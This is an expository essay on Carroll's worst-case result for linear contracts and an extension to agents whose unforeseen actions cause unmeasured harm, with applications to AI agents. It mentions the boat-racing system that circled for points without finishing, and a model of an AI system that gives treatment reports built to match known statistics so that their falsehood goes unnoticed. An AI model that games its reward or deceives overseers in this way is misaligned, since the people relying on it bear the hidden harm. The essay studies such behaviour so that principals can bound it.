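# Do worst-case contract guarantees hold when an agent's unforeseen actions have unmeasured effects?

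## The contract problem and the worst-case guarantee

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and is affected by the results. The principal can rarely watch what the agent does, but she can see something that results from it, such as a harvest, a sales figure, or a test score. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard, and contract theory is the part of economics that studies how to pay for work in spite of it. In this literature, a contract is a rule that sets the agent's pay based on whatever the principal can measure. A sales commission is one such rule, and a sharecropper's portion of the crop is another.

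The principal may not know everything the agent can do, and she may not measure everything she cares about. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that if she judges every contract by the worst that could happen under it, a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the measured outcome does at least as well as any other single contract. It also guarantees her a minimum payoff whatever unforeseen actions the agent can take. The theorem assumes that she measures everything she cares about, but an unforeseen action may well have side effects that nobody arranged to measure. Whether the guarantee holds despite such side effects matters for employment and regulation, and now also for the use of AI agents, which often find ways of doing a task that their users had not thought of.

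Incentives would be simple if agents could bear losses. The principal could sell the project to the agent for a fixed price, and the agent would run it as well as possible because he would keep any further gains. Most agents cannot pay such a price or cover the losses from a bad result, so contract theorists usually impose limited liability, which means that the agent's pay cannot fall below a minimum, normally zero. The principal can then reward the agent but not fine him, so every incentive costs her money. Pay that does not depend on the outcome gives the agent no reason to choose an action that takes effort over doing nothing.

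A principal who knew every action the agent could take, its cost and the probability of each outcome could calculate the best contract. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give a small example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. The outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. Idling costs the agent nothing and yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability, while greater effort costs 2 and yields 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. The best contract pays the agent 3 if the outcome is 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 3.5 on average. Paying the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value leaves her at most 3 on average. With n known actions, the best contract can earn her up to n times as much as the best fixed share. But a small error in the assumed costs or probabilities can change which contract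 is best, and some of these optimal contracts pay less for a better outcome. Real performance contracts tend to be much simpler, often a flat percentage, and for decades theorists had trouble explaining why.

### What counts as a contract for an AI system

When the agent is an AI system, the contract is the rule that converts its measured results into whatever the system acts to increase. During training, this rule is the reward function. In use, it may be a score or an instruction with a test of success, such as a request to change a program until its checks pass. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers misspecify rewards for much the same reasons that people write incomplete contracts, chiefly that nobody can foresee or describe every contingency. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a learning system with points in a boat-racing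 game, and the system circled around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose reward functions would have to cover every pair of input and output to be complete. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the relationship as a game in which the provider of the reward model moves first, and the language model responds with the behaviour that scores best after subtracting a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Some contracts with AI agents involve money. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) proposes paying for delegated work by its reviewed quality, not by the amount of computation. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent receives a fixed share of the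 value of its answers, and the hidden action is its choice of language model and of how much text that model generates.

### Carroll's model

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) models an action as a pair (F, c). F is the probability distribution of the measured outcome y that the action produces, and c is the action's cost to the agent, which may be money or effort and cannot be negative. The model includes no other features of an action. Outcomes range from zero to some maximum.

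The principal knows a set of actions A₀ that the agent can certainly take. At least one of them has an expected outcome greater than its cost. The agent's true set, A, contains everything in A₀ and possibly more, and the principal has no probabilities for what the extra actions might be. She offers a contract that pays the agent w(y) for outcome y, where w(y) is never negative. The agent, who knows A, picks the action with the highest expected pay minus cost, E[w(y)] − c, and the principal receives y − w(y). Both sides care only about expected amounts.

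The principal ranks contracts by their guarantee, the lowest expected payoff that a contract can leave her over every set A that contains A₀:

V(w) = inf over A ⊇ A₀ of E[y − w(y)]

This is a severe test because the agent may have whatever extra action is worst for the principal, as long as the agent would want to take it. That condition keeps the guarantee above zero.

### The guarantee of a fixed share

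Let the contract be linear, w(y) = αy, with α between 0 and 1, and write U₀ for the most the agent can earn, net of cost, from the known actions under this contract. Whatever action the agent ends up choosing must be worth at least U₀ to the agent, since the known actions are still there to fall back on. Costs are never negative, so expected pay is at least as large as the agent's net payoff:

E[w(y)] ≥ E[w(y)] − c ≥ U₀

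The principal's side of the bargain is proportional to the agent's pay. For every unit that goes to the agent as a share α, she keeps (1 − α)/α units:

y − w(y) = ((1 − α)/α) × w(y)

Taking expectations and putting the two lines together gives the guarantee:

E[y − w(y)] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U₀

The principal does not need to know anything about the unforeseen actions except that the agent will not accept less than U₀. Because the agent's share is fixed, this lower bound on the agent's payoff implies a lower bound on the principal's. Her bound is exact, because an unforeseen action might cost nothing and pay the agent barely more than U₀.

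Suppose an agent has one known action, which yields 100 for certain at a cost of 25. If the contract pays the agent a share α of the output, the agent earns 100α − 25 from this action.

| Share α | Agent's payoff from the known action | Factor (1 − α)/α | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 15 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.625 | 37.5 | 0.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0.33 | 16.7 |
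| 1 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

A share of one quarter is the cheapest way to get the known action done. If the agent could do nothing else, the principal would keep 75. But this share leaves the agent with no net gain, so a costless action with almost no output would be at least as attractive to him, and the principal's guarantee is zero. With a half share, she keeps only 50 if the agent takes the known action, but she is guaranteed 25. Her payoff could fall to about that level if the agent had a costless action that yields slightly more than 50, because he would earn slightly more than 25 from it and prefer it to the known action.

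In this case, an unknown action that benefits the agent leaves the principal worse off than the known action would have. The agent gains a little by switching, while the principal's take falls from 50 to about 25. This can happen because the fixed share ties her payoff to the agent's gross pay rather than the agent's pay net of cost, so the agent can gain from an action that costs less even if it produces a smaller outcome. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives a common reading of the theorem, that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. That reading is correct only in the sense that the principal is left with something.

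The best share follows from a little calculus. For one known action with expected outcome E[y] and cost c, the guarantee is

((1 − α)/α) × (αE[y] − c) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α

Its slope in α is −E[y] + c/α², which is zero at

α* = √(c/E[y])

and putting this share back into the formula gives a guarantee of

(√E[y] − √c)²

For an action with expected output 100 and cost 25, the share is √0.25 = 0.5 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25, as in the table. If the principal knows several actions, she applies the formula to the one with the largest difference √E[y] − √c. Carroll's earlier and shorter account in *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013) uses an action that yields 90 at a cost of 10, for which a share of one third guarantees 40. The formula also gives one third as the best share for that action.

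The agent just breaks even on the known action at a share of c/E[y], so the best share, which is the square root of that ratio, is always above the minimum. Sreenivas and Larson derive the same square-root rule for a principal who knows the agent's technology completely. Her best share for a given language model is the square root of the lowest share at which the agent finds it worthwhile to use that model.

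### Why no other contract guarantees more

Suppose the principal instead pays a bonus of 50 for any outcome of 80 or more and nothing below that. If the agent takes the known action, the agent nets 25 and the principal keeps 50, exactly as under the half share. But the agent may also have an unforeseen action, such as a costless gamble that yields 80 half the time, or very slightly more often, and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay from the gamble is 25, enough to tempt the agent away from the known action. The expected outcome is 40, so the principal is left with 15, which is the bonus's guarantee.

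Carroll's proof shows that every contract with a worse shape than a straight line has a weakness of this sort, which a linear contract can fix. Any contract w(y), even one with jumps or caps, can be drawn as a curve with the outcome on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. An action leads to various outcomes with various probabilities, so its expected outcome and expected pay mark a point that is an average of points on the curve. All such averages fill the curve's convex hull, the region that a rubber band stretched around the curve would enclose. The agent will never choose a point lower than U₀(w), the value of the best known action under this contract. Among the points at or above that height, the worst for the principal is the point Q where expected outcome exceeds expected pay by the least. Except in some trivial cases, Q lies where the horizontal line at height U₀(w) meets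 the left-hand edge of the hull.

Now lay a straight line against the hull so that it touches at Q and does not cut through. Every point of the curve lies on the line or to its right. In symbols, there are numbers κ and λ, with λ positive, such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every outcome y

and the guarantee of the contract is exactly κ + λU₀(w). So even a crooked contract owes its guarantee to a linear relation between the two sides' payoffs, although for a crooked contract the relation is only an inequality.

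The line itself can serve as a contract, w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ). It pays at least as much as w at every outcome, so the known actions are worth at least as much to the agent as before. Under w′ the inequality becomes an equality, so the principal's expected payoff is at least κ + λU₀(w′), which is no lower than her original guarantee. If the line includes a flat sum that the agent receives even when the outcome is zero, removing it saves the principal that sum without changing the agent's choice among actions. The resulting contract pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome, 1/(1 + λ), and its guarantee is at least as good as that of the original contract. Since the guarantee varies continuously with the share, some share is best, and no single contract of any shape can beat it (Carroll's Theorem 1).

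For the bonus, the line runs from the origin to the point where the outcome is 80 and pay is 50. With κ equal to 0 and λ equal to 0.6, the line gives the agent a 0.625 share of the outcome. Its guarantee is 22.5, above 15, and lowering the share to one half raises the guarantee to 25.

By Carroll's theorem, a fixed share is among the best contracts, but it is not always the only one. If the principal raises the bonus threshold to 100, the bonus also guarantees her 25, because the tempting gamble would then have to yield 100 half the time. Carroll proves that the fixed share is the only best contract if every known action, apart from doing nothing at no cost, has some chance of producing any outcome in the range. An action that yields 100 for certain does not meet this condition.

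Before Carroll, Hurwicz and Shapiro had shown in 1978 that linear sharing was optimal under a different worst-case test and a special form of cost, and Sylvain Chassang had published the lower bound for a fixed share in 2013. Carroll added the proof that any contract can be improved into a linear one, with almost no restriction on the known actions. The conclusion also holds under many changes to the model. A fixed share remains optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for producing each expected outcome, which rules out the costless windfalls of the basic version, or if she must promise the agent a minimum expected payoff. When she can observe several variables, the best contract is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Offering the agent a menu of contracts does not raise the guarantee. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) applies a worst-case test to a principal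 who has only partial information about the distribution of outcomes that the agent's effort produces, and linear contracts perform well there too.

### Drawing the share at random

Different shares can have different worst cases. Under a half share, the damaging extra action yielded about 50 at no cost. A principal who knew that the agent had this action could offer almost no pay and still collect about 50. Carroll proved that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, the principal could do strictly better against any particular set of actions if she knew which set she faced. He suggested that she might therefore gain by choosing her contract at random, but left the question open.

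Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, settled it. They first showed that the principal can replace every contract in a random mixture with a linear one, keeping the probabilities as they were, and lose nothing. They then found the best mixture. Writing U₀(α) for the agent's best payoff from known actions under share α, the highest possible guarantee is

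max over α of U₀(α) / (−ln(1 − α))

In the running example, U₀(α) is 100α − 25. The maximum is about 38, at a share of about 0.62, which is about 50 percent more than the 25 that a single share can guarantee. The principal draws the agent's share from between 0 and 0.62, with larger shares somewhat more likely than smaller ones, and the average is about 0.36. About 28 percent of the time, the agent gets more than the half share that would be best without randomising. Under the worst set of actions, the agent responds to a larger share with just enough extra output that the principal gets about 38 whatever share she drew, so she has no reason to go back on the draw.

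As the cost of the only known action approaches its expected outcome, the ratio of the guarantee with randomising to the ordinary one grows without limit. This gain requires the agent's set of actions to be fixed before the share is drawn. If new actions could appear in response to the drawn share, the problem would revert to Carroll's and randomising would add nothing. A production process or a given worker's skills plausibly meet this requirement, but an agent that learns its share and then looks for new methods may not. In either case the agent faces a linear contract, so the reason for linking the two sides' payoffs by a fixed proportion still holds.

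### What the proof needs

The principal must consider a wide range of extra actions possible. The worst point Q has to lie on the edge of the hull, and it does because some conceivable action could put it there. She gets the same guarantee even if she believes the agent has at most one action she does not know of, provided it could be any action. Considering only slight variations on the actions she knows is not enough. The more exactly she can predict the agent's responses, the more all-or-nothing schemes tend to have the advantage, as in the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. Wang and colleagues find the same for language models. They assume that the provider of the reward model knows exactly how the language model will respond. The best reward within a fixed range is then the maximum for every response the user values above a certain threshold and zero for every response below it.

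Limited liability is equally necessary. Without it, the principal in the example could charge the agent 75 in advance and hand over the entire outcome. The agent could still break even with the known action, and the principal would be certain of 75 no matter how many unforeseen actions there were. If the minimum payment is a constant other than zero, the best contract pays that constant plus a share of the outcome.

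Carroll also assumes that an agent who is indifferent between actions picks the one the principal prefers. Kambhampati and colleagues assume the opposite, that ties go against the principal, and obtain the same best guarantee. The only difference is in a corner case where the principal would ideally pay nothing and must instead offer a vanishingly small share. The requirement that costs cannot be negative matters more because it excludes actions the agent would enjoy or profit from even without the pay. Carroll warns that the model does not suit cases where such private benefits could be very large.

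Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, asked which features of an agent's behaviour the argument depends on. They replaced the description of actions and costs with the set of outcome distributions that the principal thinks might follow from each contract, and showed that two conditions on this set are enough for the argument to hold.

- **Richness.** If some distribution might follow from a contract, then so might any other with the same expected outcome and an equal or higher expected payment to the agent.
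- **Responsiveness.** Suppose the principal changes the contract so that every distribution that might have followed before now pays at least as much as it did, while some distribution that would not have followed pays no more than it did. Then the latter still does not follow.

Richness means that the agent may find the highest-paying way to deliver any average outcome. Responsiveness means that the agent does not move towards an option when that option's pay has become worse relative to the alternatives. If both conditions hold, then for any contract there is a linear one with at least as good a guarantee. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, an ordinary agent whose actions are all known satisfies Responsiveness, but the best contract for that agent is usually not linear.

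Responsiveness can fail when there is an intermediary between the principal and the agent. Walton and Carroll consider a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn pays a worker. Linear contracts remain best for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but suspects that there is still more to know. If the supervisor knows no more than the principal and also plans for the worst case, a nonlinear contract can be better. Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. If Responsiveness fails between contracts that are serious candidates, then a nonlinear contract is strictly better for at least one way the principal could value the outcomes.

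Responsiveness needs to be checked for AI agents rather than assumed. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that it is plausible and useful to treat AI agents as maximising pay minus cost, partly because the firms that supply them do maximise profit. They also point out that how an AI agent reacts to incentives is less clear than for a human worker and depends on its training, and that the supplier's interests matter as well as the agent's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the difference at the start of the relationship, where a human worker arrives with preferences but an AI system is given its goal by a designer. Once the designer has fixed a reward that differs from what people value, however, the system and its designer are in a familiar kind of strategic conflict.

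The last requirement is that the principal's payoff equals exactly y minus pay. The equation that turns the agent's floor into hers, y − w(y) = ((1 − α)/α) × w(y), depends on this. Training rewards already depart from it in a harmless way. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that a person who oversees training cares about the behaviour that rewards bring about and not about the rewards themselves, so her payoff is y alone. If the agent weighs reward against cost as before, any action it prefers to the known one in the running example must satisfy 100α − 25 ≤ αE[y], so the expected outcome is at least 100 − 25/α. Because rewards don't reduce her payoff, she has no reason to hold α down, and she can bring this floor as close to 100 as she likes by scaling the reward up. Strong incentives then seem to have no downside, but the calculation still assumes that y is everything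 she wants. In the boat race, y was the number of points, which the system collected, but the designers had wanted it to finish the course.

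## What unmeasured harm does to the guarantee

A boat that circles for points and never finishes the race produces a high measured outcome, along with a loss that the points do not show. To bring such losses into Carroll's model, let every action have a second result besides the outcome y: a harm h that the principal suffers. Harm is zero or positive and comes in the same units as y. An action is then a joint probability distribution over y and h, together with a cost c to the agent, and the principal's payoff becomes

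y − h − w(y)

The agent's payoff is still w(y) − c, so the harm does not affect it. Pay cannot depend on h because nobody measures it. If somebody did, the principal could charge the agent for it. Unforeseen actions might also bring the principal unmeasured benefits, but she cannot count on those if she judges contracts by their worst case.

Two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The known actions do no harm, and one of them is idling, which costs the agent nothing and produces nothing. An unforeseen action may combine any outcomes with any amount of harm, up to whatever limit the principal knows.

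The derivation below is original and applies Carroll's method to this changed payoff. Two published models each contain part of the problem. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* separates the principal's benefit from an action, u(a), from the signal that determines pay, and linear contracts still have the best worst case. But the principal in that model knows every action, its benefit to her and the average signal it produces, so she can work out in advance which action a linear contract will lead to and what it will be worth to her. The benefit u(a) is also never negative. Walton and Carroll allow unforeseen actions, and in one part of their paper they treat the principal's value for each outcome as a separate quantity, as when a supplier can make several goods. But their contracts can set a price for each good, so the principal can pay for everything she values.

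### The step that fails

Harm does not enter the agent's payoff, so under a fixed share α, any action he chooses must still be worth at least U₀ to him. This means αE[y] ≥ U₀, so the expected measured outcome E[y] is still at least U₀/α. In the running example, where the known action yields 100 at a cost of 25, a half share keeps the expected measured outcome at 50 or more.

The next step in Carroll's argument turned the agent's floor into the principal's, but now she must subtract the harm:

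E[y − h − w(y)] ≥ ((1 − α)/α) × U₀ − E[h]

The agent's choice of action puts no limit on E[h]. Kambhampati and colleagues write the worst case as a problem in which an adversary designs the unforeseen action, choosing its outcome probabilities and its cost to minimise what the principal keeps. The main constraint is that the agent must earn at least U₀ from the action. If the adversary can also choose h, the harm reduces what the principal keeps but does not affect that constraint. The adversary therefore makes h as large as possible, whatever the contract.

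A harmful action can look normal to the principal. Suppose the agent finds a shortcut that yields the same 100 at no cost to him but does damage along the way. Under a half share he nets 50 from the shortcut and 25 from the known action, so he takes the shortcut. The principal observes an outcome of 100, as she expected. The shortcut doubles the agent's earnings but can leave the principal worse off than if she had never hired him. The reading of the theorem in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, that whatever benefits the agent also benefits the principal, therefore fails even in its weak sense.

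### Harm with a fixed ceiling

Sometimes the principal knows the largest harm, H, that any action can do to her. A tenant farmer can exhaust a field, for example, but he cannot destroy more than the field is worth.

Take any contract under which some unforeseen action could tempt the agent. The worst such action is the same as before with a harm of H attached, so the guarantee falls by exactly H. Since every one of these contracts loses the same amount, their ranking does not change. The best share is still √(c/E[y]), and its guarantee is

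(√E[y] − √c)² − H

Nonlinear contracts still can't guarantee more than the best linear contract. The only change Carroll's proof needs is to subtract H from κ in the inequality y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y).

In the running example, the guarantee without harm was 25. It is 15 if H is 10, and −5 if H is 30. In the original model, a principal who paid a share of the outcome could not have a negative guarantee, because she never paid out more than she took in. Once H exceeds 25, she would do better not to hire the agent, which leaves her at zero. Paying him nothing also leaves her at zero, but only under an assumption about ties that matters a good deal here.

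The criterion is severe when H is 30. Under it, the principal turns away an agent who would leave her 50 by taking the known action, because he might have a costless action that yields barely more than 50 and does the full 30 of damage. Neither the low yield nor the damage would be enough on its own to put her off. The free shortcut that yields 100 and does 30 of damage would still leave her 20. A principal who finds the combination far-fetched has reason to think the criterion too cautious.

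Drawing the share at random helps her here too. Kambhampati and colleagues' random contract guarantees about 38 in this example when there is no unmeasured harm. Harm can take away at most H, so when H is 30 she is still guaranteed about 8, and hiring is worthwhile after all. This works only if the agent's set of actions does not depend on the share she draws.

### Harm in proportion to the outcome

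Other harms grow with the activity, as when each extra bushel of grain depletes the farm's soil. Suppose the principal knows that harm is never more than a fraction 1 − θ of the outcome y. Then she can be sure that at least a fraction θ of y is a real gain. At θ = 0.64, damage elsewhere may cancel up to 36 percent of the outcome.

In the worst case she receives θy where she used to receive y. This is Carroll's original problem with a smaller output, so his theorem applies to it directly, and a fixed share is again among the best contracts. For each unit she pays out under a share α, she now keeps (θ − α)/α units, and her guarantee is

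((θ − α)/α) × (αE[y] − c) = θE[y] + c − αE[y] − θc/α

The slope in α is −E[y] + θc/α², which is zero at

α* = √(θc/E[y])

and the guarantee at this share is

(√(θE[y]) − √c)²

When θ is 0.64, the best share in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the guarantee falls from 25 to (8 − 5)² = 9. The table compares this with the result if she ignores the harm and keeps paying one half, assuming no outcome can exceed 100.

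| θ | Best share | Guarantee at the best share | Guarantee at a half share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.81 | 0.45 | 16 | 15.5 |
| 0.64 | 0.40 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.49 | 0.35 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 1 | −14 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −25 |

Ignoring the harm costs the principal little while θ is well above one half. Below one half, she pays more per unit of outcome than the unit is sure to be worth, so each additional unit lowers her worst-case payoff. The most harmful actions for her are then very productive ones. For example, the agent would gladly use a costless method that yields 100, but with θ at 0.36 the principal would lose 14 in the worst case.

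The guarantee falls to zero at θ = 0.25 because the agent needs a share of at least one quarter to cover the cost of the known action. As θ falls, the best share drops towards that minimum. When it gets there, an unforeseen action that yields 100 may do 75 of harm, equal to the known action's whole surplus. If harm can include both a proportional part and a fixed part of up to H, the best share is the same as for proportional harm alone, and the guarantee is lower by H.

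When the agent is an AI system in training and the reward costs the principal nothing, neither a proportional nor a fixed ceiling on harm gives her a reason to weaken the reward. The expected outcome is still at least 100 − 25/α. With proportional harm, her payoff is at least θ(100 − 25/α), which approaches 64 as α grows if θ is 0.64. With a fixed ceiling, her guaranteed payoff approaches 100 − H. The best share fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the paid version only because she had to pay the agent from a smaller guaranteed gain. A worst-case argument for weaker training rewards would need another premise, such as that stronger rewards raise the ceiling on harm.

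### When the ceiling depends on the outcome

Sometimes an unusually high outcome is itself a warning sign. A principal might know that outcomes up to 100 are harmless and that anything beyond 100 may come from a method that does damage. Let H(y) be the most harm that can accompany an outcome of y, and define its worst-case value as

v(y) = y − H(y)

Carroll's proof still works if v(y) replaces y, because the principal can calculate v(y) from what she measures. One of the best contracts then pays a fixed share of the amount by which v(y) exceeds its lowest possible value. Where outcomes and values are separate, Walton and Carroll define a linear contract in much the same way, as one that pays in proportion to the principal's value for the outcome.

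Suppose outcomes can go up to 200 and each unit above 100 may bring 2 units of harm. The worst-case value v(y) rises to 100 at an outcome of 100 and then falls to zero at 200. If the principal pays half of v(y), the agent gets 50 for an outcome of 100, 25 for an outcome of 150 and nothing for an outcome of 200. Her guarantee is 25, the same as with no harm. Under an ordinary half share, by contrast, she would pay the agent 100 for a costless method that yields 200, and after 200 of harm she would lose 100.

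Carroll's conclusion about paying the agent a share of the measured outcome therefore still holds when the ceiling on harm is a constant, a fixed fraction of y, or the sum of the two. With other ceilings, a contract that stops rewarding suspiciously good results can be better. But to design one, the principal has to know how the possible harm varies with the outcome, which is hard to learn when nobody measures the harm.

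### Harm without a ceiling

If the principal knows no limit on harm, any contract that makes the agent willing to take a costly action has a guarantee of minus infinity, whatever its form. The agent may have a shortcut that produces the same distribution of outcomes at no cost. He strictly prefers the shortcut because his expected pay is the same and he saves the cost of the known action. The shortcut can do any amount of harm, so the principal can't be sure of any minimum payoff.

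A share too small to get the known action done is no safer. With a 1 percent share, the most the agent can earn from the known actions is zero, by idling. He would then prefer an unforeseen, costless action that yields a single unit of output, and that action may also do unlimited harm. Randomising does not help either, since any chance of offering an incentive brings the same chance of an unlimited loss.

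Carroll's criterion can no longer rank these contracts, because a half share, a bonus and a 1 percent commission all have the same guarantee. Few people would think the three equally dangerous, and the tie doesn't show that they are equally bad, or that incentives are never worthwhile when the possible harm has no known limit. But the criterion can't help a principal decide how strong an incentive should be. That decision requires either a limit on harm or some idea of how likely harm is.

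### Flat pay and the breaking of ties

Flat pay does not rule out the problem. An agent who earns the same whatever he does has no reason to look for shortcuts, but he is also indifferent between idling and any costless action, including a disastrous one.

Carroll assumes that an agent who is indifferent between actions picks the one that is best for the principal. An agent on flat pay then never does worse for her than idling, so her guarantee is zero (before any flat wage), however large the possible harm. If ties go against her instead, the agent may pick the disaster, and her guarantee is −H, or minus infinity if the harm has no upper limit. Carroll concedes that his assumption may seem at odds with a worst-case analysis. He justifies it as shorthand for the usual idea that a contract consists of a payment rule and a recommended action, which the agent follows when he has no reason to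 do otherwise.

In the original model, the rule matters only when the best contract pays nothing, and Peng and Tang (2024) found the same for random contracts in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*. Even when the best contract pays nothing, paying the agent a tiny share gets the principal nearly the same result.

Unmeasured harm removes that remedy. Suppose the agent in the running example also has a known, harmless and costless action that yields 40. Without harm, the best contract is to pay him nothing and rely on him to produce the 40.

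| Possible harm | No pay, ties go the principal's way | No pay, ties go against her | A tiny share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | just under 40 |
| Up to 30 | 40 | −30 | just under 10 |
| No ceiling | 40 | −∞ | −∞ |

In the top row, the tiny share recovers almost everything because it makes the agent strictly prefer 40 to anything less. In the lower rows, it also makes him strictly prefer a harmful action that yields 41. A principal who can rely on the agent to break ties in her favor should pay him nothing, because even a small incentive removes his indifference.

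Having the agent break ties in the principal's favour is not enough unless he also has a harmless way of doing nothing. Suppose that idling is not certain to be available, perhaps because the agent is running a process he cannot simply leave alone, and that the only known action yields 100 at a cost of 25. Without pay, he would strictly prefer any costless action, however harmful, to the known one, so there would be no tie for the rule to settle. Not hiring him is different from hiring him on flat pay if it denies him the means to do harm.

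A contract with a real incentive can also keep its guarantee under unlimited harm in one special case, when the principal knows the minimum cost of producing each expected outcome. Suppose an expected outcome of y always costs the agent at least y²/400. Under a half share, the most he can earn from any action is 25, by producing 100 at a cost of 25, and the known action already offers him that. No other action can be better for him, so if he breaks ties in the principal's favor, her guarantee is 50 however large the possible harm. But if the true minimum cost is even slightly lower than she believes, he may prefer a harmful action, and she loses the guarantee.

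### Private benefits are a different problem

Carroll warns that the model does not suit cases where the agent might gain very large private benefits, for example by stealing all the output. The model can accommodate private benefits up to a known size. This warning concerns the agent's gains and does not cover unmeasured harm.

Let b be the largest private benefit. An action that the agent prefers to the known one must still be worth at least U₀ to him, but up to b of that may come from the benefit, so his expected pay may be as low as U₀ − b. This has the same effect as adding b to the cost of the known action. The best share becomes √((c + b)/E[y]) and the guarantee becomes (√E[y] − √(c + b))². In the running example, if b is 11, the best share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the guarantee falls from 25 to 16. If b is 75, the whole surplus from the known action, no contract guarantees the principal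 anything.

So the principal should give the agent a larger share of the outcome when he can gain a private benefit, but a smaller one when he does harm in proportion to the outcome. A larger share reduces the incentive to steal, because a thief gains less by taking output he partly owns, and theft also lowers the measured outcome and therefore his pay. An agent who is indifferent to the harm has no such private incentive for pay to offset. Unmeasured harm can also leave the principal with much less than zero, whereas an agent who steals everything leaves her with zero.

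Carroll's warning therefore does not cover unmeasured harm. An action can satisfy every assumption he makes about the agent, give the agent no private benefit, and still ruin the principal. Such an action violates his assumption that she receives exactly y − w(y).

The two problems are worse in combination. If the agent gets even a slight private benefit from a harmful action, he is no longer indifferent under flat pay and will choose that action over idling, whatever the rule for ties. Flat pay is therefore safe only if he gets no private benefit from any harmful action and also acts with goodwill when he is indifferent.

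### What a known bound is worth

Knowing what the agent cannot do is valuable in the original model too, and it can change which contract is best. In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) studies an investor who knows one way an entrepreneur can turn effort into profit and suspects there are others. The investor also knows the worst distribution of profits that any of these ways could produce.

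In Antić's example, profit is 0, 1/2 or 1. If the entrepreneur puts in effort e, at a personal cost of e²/2, the known method yields a profit of 1/2 with probability 2e/3 and a profit of 1 with probability e²/3. The efficient level of effort is 1. Antić looks for the contract that is best for the entrepreneur among those that give the investor the required expected return of at least 1/48.

| What the investor knows about other methods | Best contract | Effort | Entrepreneur's payoff |
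|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | She takes about 0.03 if profit is 1/2 and nothing if profit is 1 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| The chance of zero profit is at most 5/6 | Debt: she takes 1/8 whenever there is a profit | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Nothing | Equity: she takes 25 percent of the profit | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

An investor who fears every possible method needs a fixed share, or equity, for safety, as in Carroll's theorem. If the investor can rule out the worst distributions, debt becomes acceptable. Debt encourages more effort because the entrepreneur keeps everything above a fixed repayment. In general, Antić finds that the efficient contract moves from equity towards debt as the lower bound approaches the known method, and that it mixes the two in some intermediate cases.

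This bound applies to measured profit and does not limit harm that profit does not reflect. In the example, an unmeasured loss of 1/48, about 2 percent of the highest possible profit, would cancel the investor's guarantee under either the equity contract or the debt contract. Protection against harm requires a bound on harm itself. In the running example, if the principal learns that harm cannot exceed 10 when she had feared 30, her best guarantee from a single contract rises from zero, which she gets by not hiring, to 15. If she had known no limit before, she can also compare incentives again.

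The principal may be able to create a bound where none exists. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a designer who consults an AI system about which patients to treat without knowing whether the system's objective is to help or to harm. The model has no payments. The designer controls only which patient attributes the system receives, and she checks its reports against what she already knows about the population. She gains 1 from a correct treatment and loses 1 from an unnecessary one.

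Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the system an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. At best, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this truthfully, and her payoff is 0.4 per patient. At worst, the groups are the same, but the system reports that nobody in the smaller group and two thirds of the larger group need treatment. She cannot detect that the report is false, because it matches the overall figure of 40 percent. She therefore treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and her payoff is −0.6 per patient.

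The designer can limit the damage by giving the system less information. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute separates only 1 percent of the population from the rest, the system can cause at most that 1 percent to be mistreated. Fudenberg and Liang's system may act against the designer, while the agent in the contract model is indifferent to harming her, but a worst-case calculation gives the same result for both. Limiting the information also reduces the good that a helpful system can do. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of each group of patients need treatment, giving the system more influence improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate, so a designer who gives enough weight to the worst case tells the system nothing.

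Limiting the scope of a task has a similar drawback in the running example. If the principal delegates only a tenth of the work, and the outcome, the cost and the possible harm all shrink to a tenth, then her guarantee also becomes a tenth of 25 − H. With H at 30, it rises from −5 to −0.5 but is still negative. If the full task was not worth delegating, a smaller one can be worth delegating only if the restriction reduces the possible harm by a larger proportion than it reduces the useful work.

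## First view: measure the harm and charge the agent for it

The guarantee fails because harm lowers the principal's payoff but not the agent's pay. The most direct remedy is to measure the harm and deduct it from the agent's pay. Carroll's theorem extends to contracts of this kind. A principal who can measure harm recovers much of her guarantee, and in some cases all of it. But the agent may be too poor to pay for the harm he does, and new kinds of harm may appear faster than anyone learns to measure them.

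### Contracts on several measured variables

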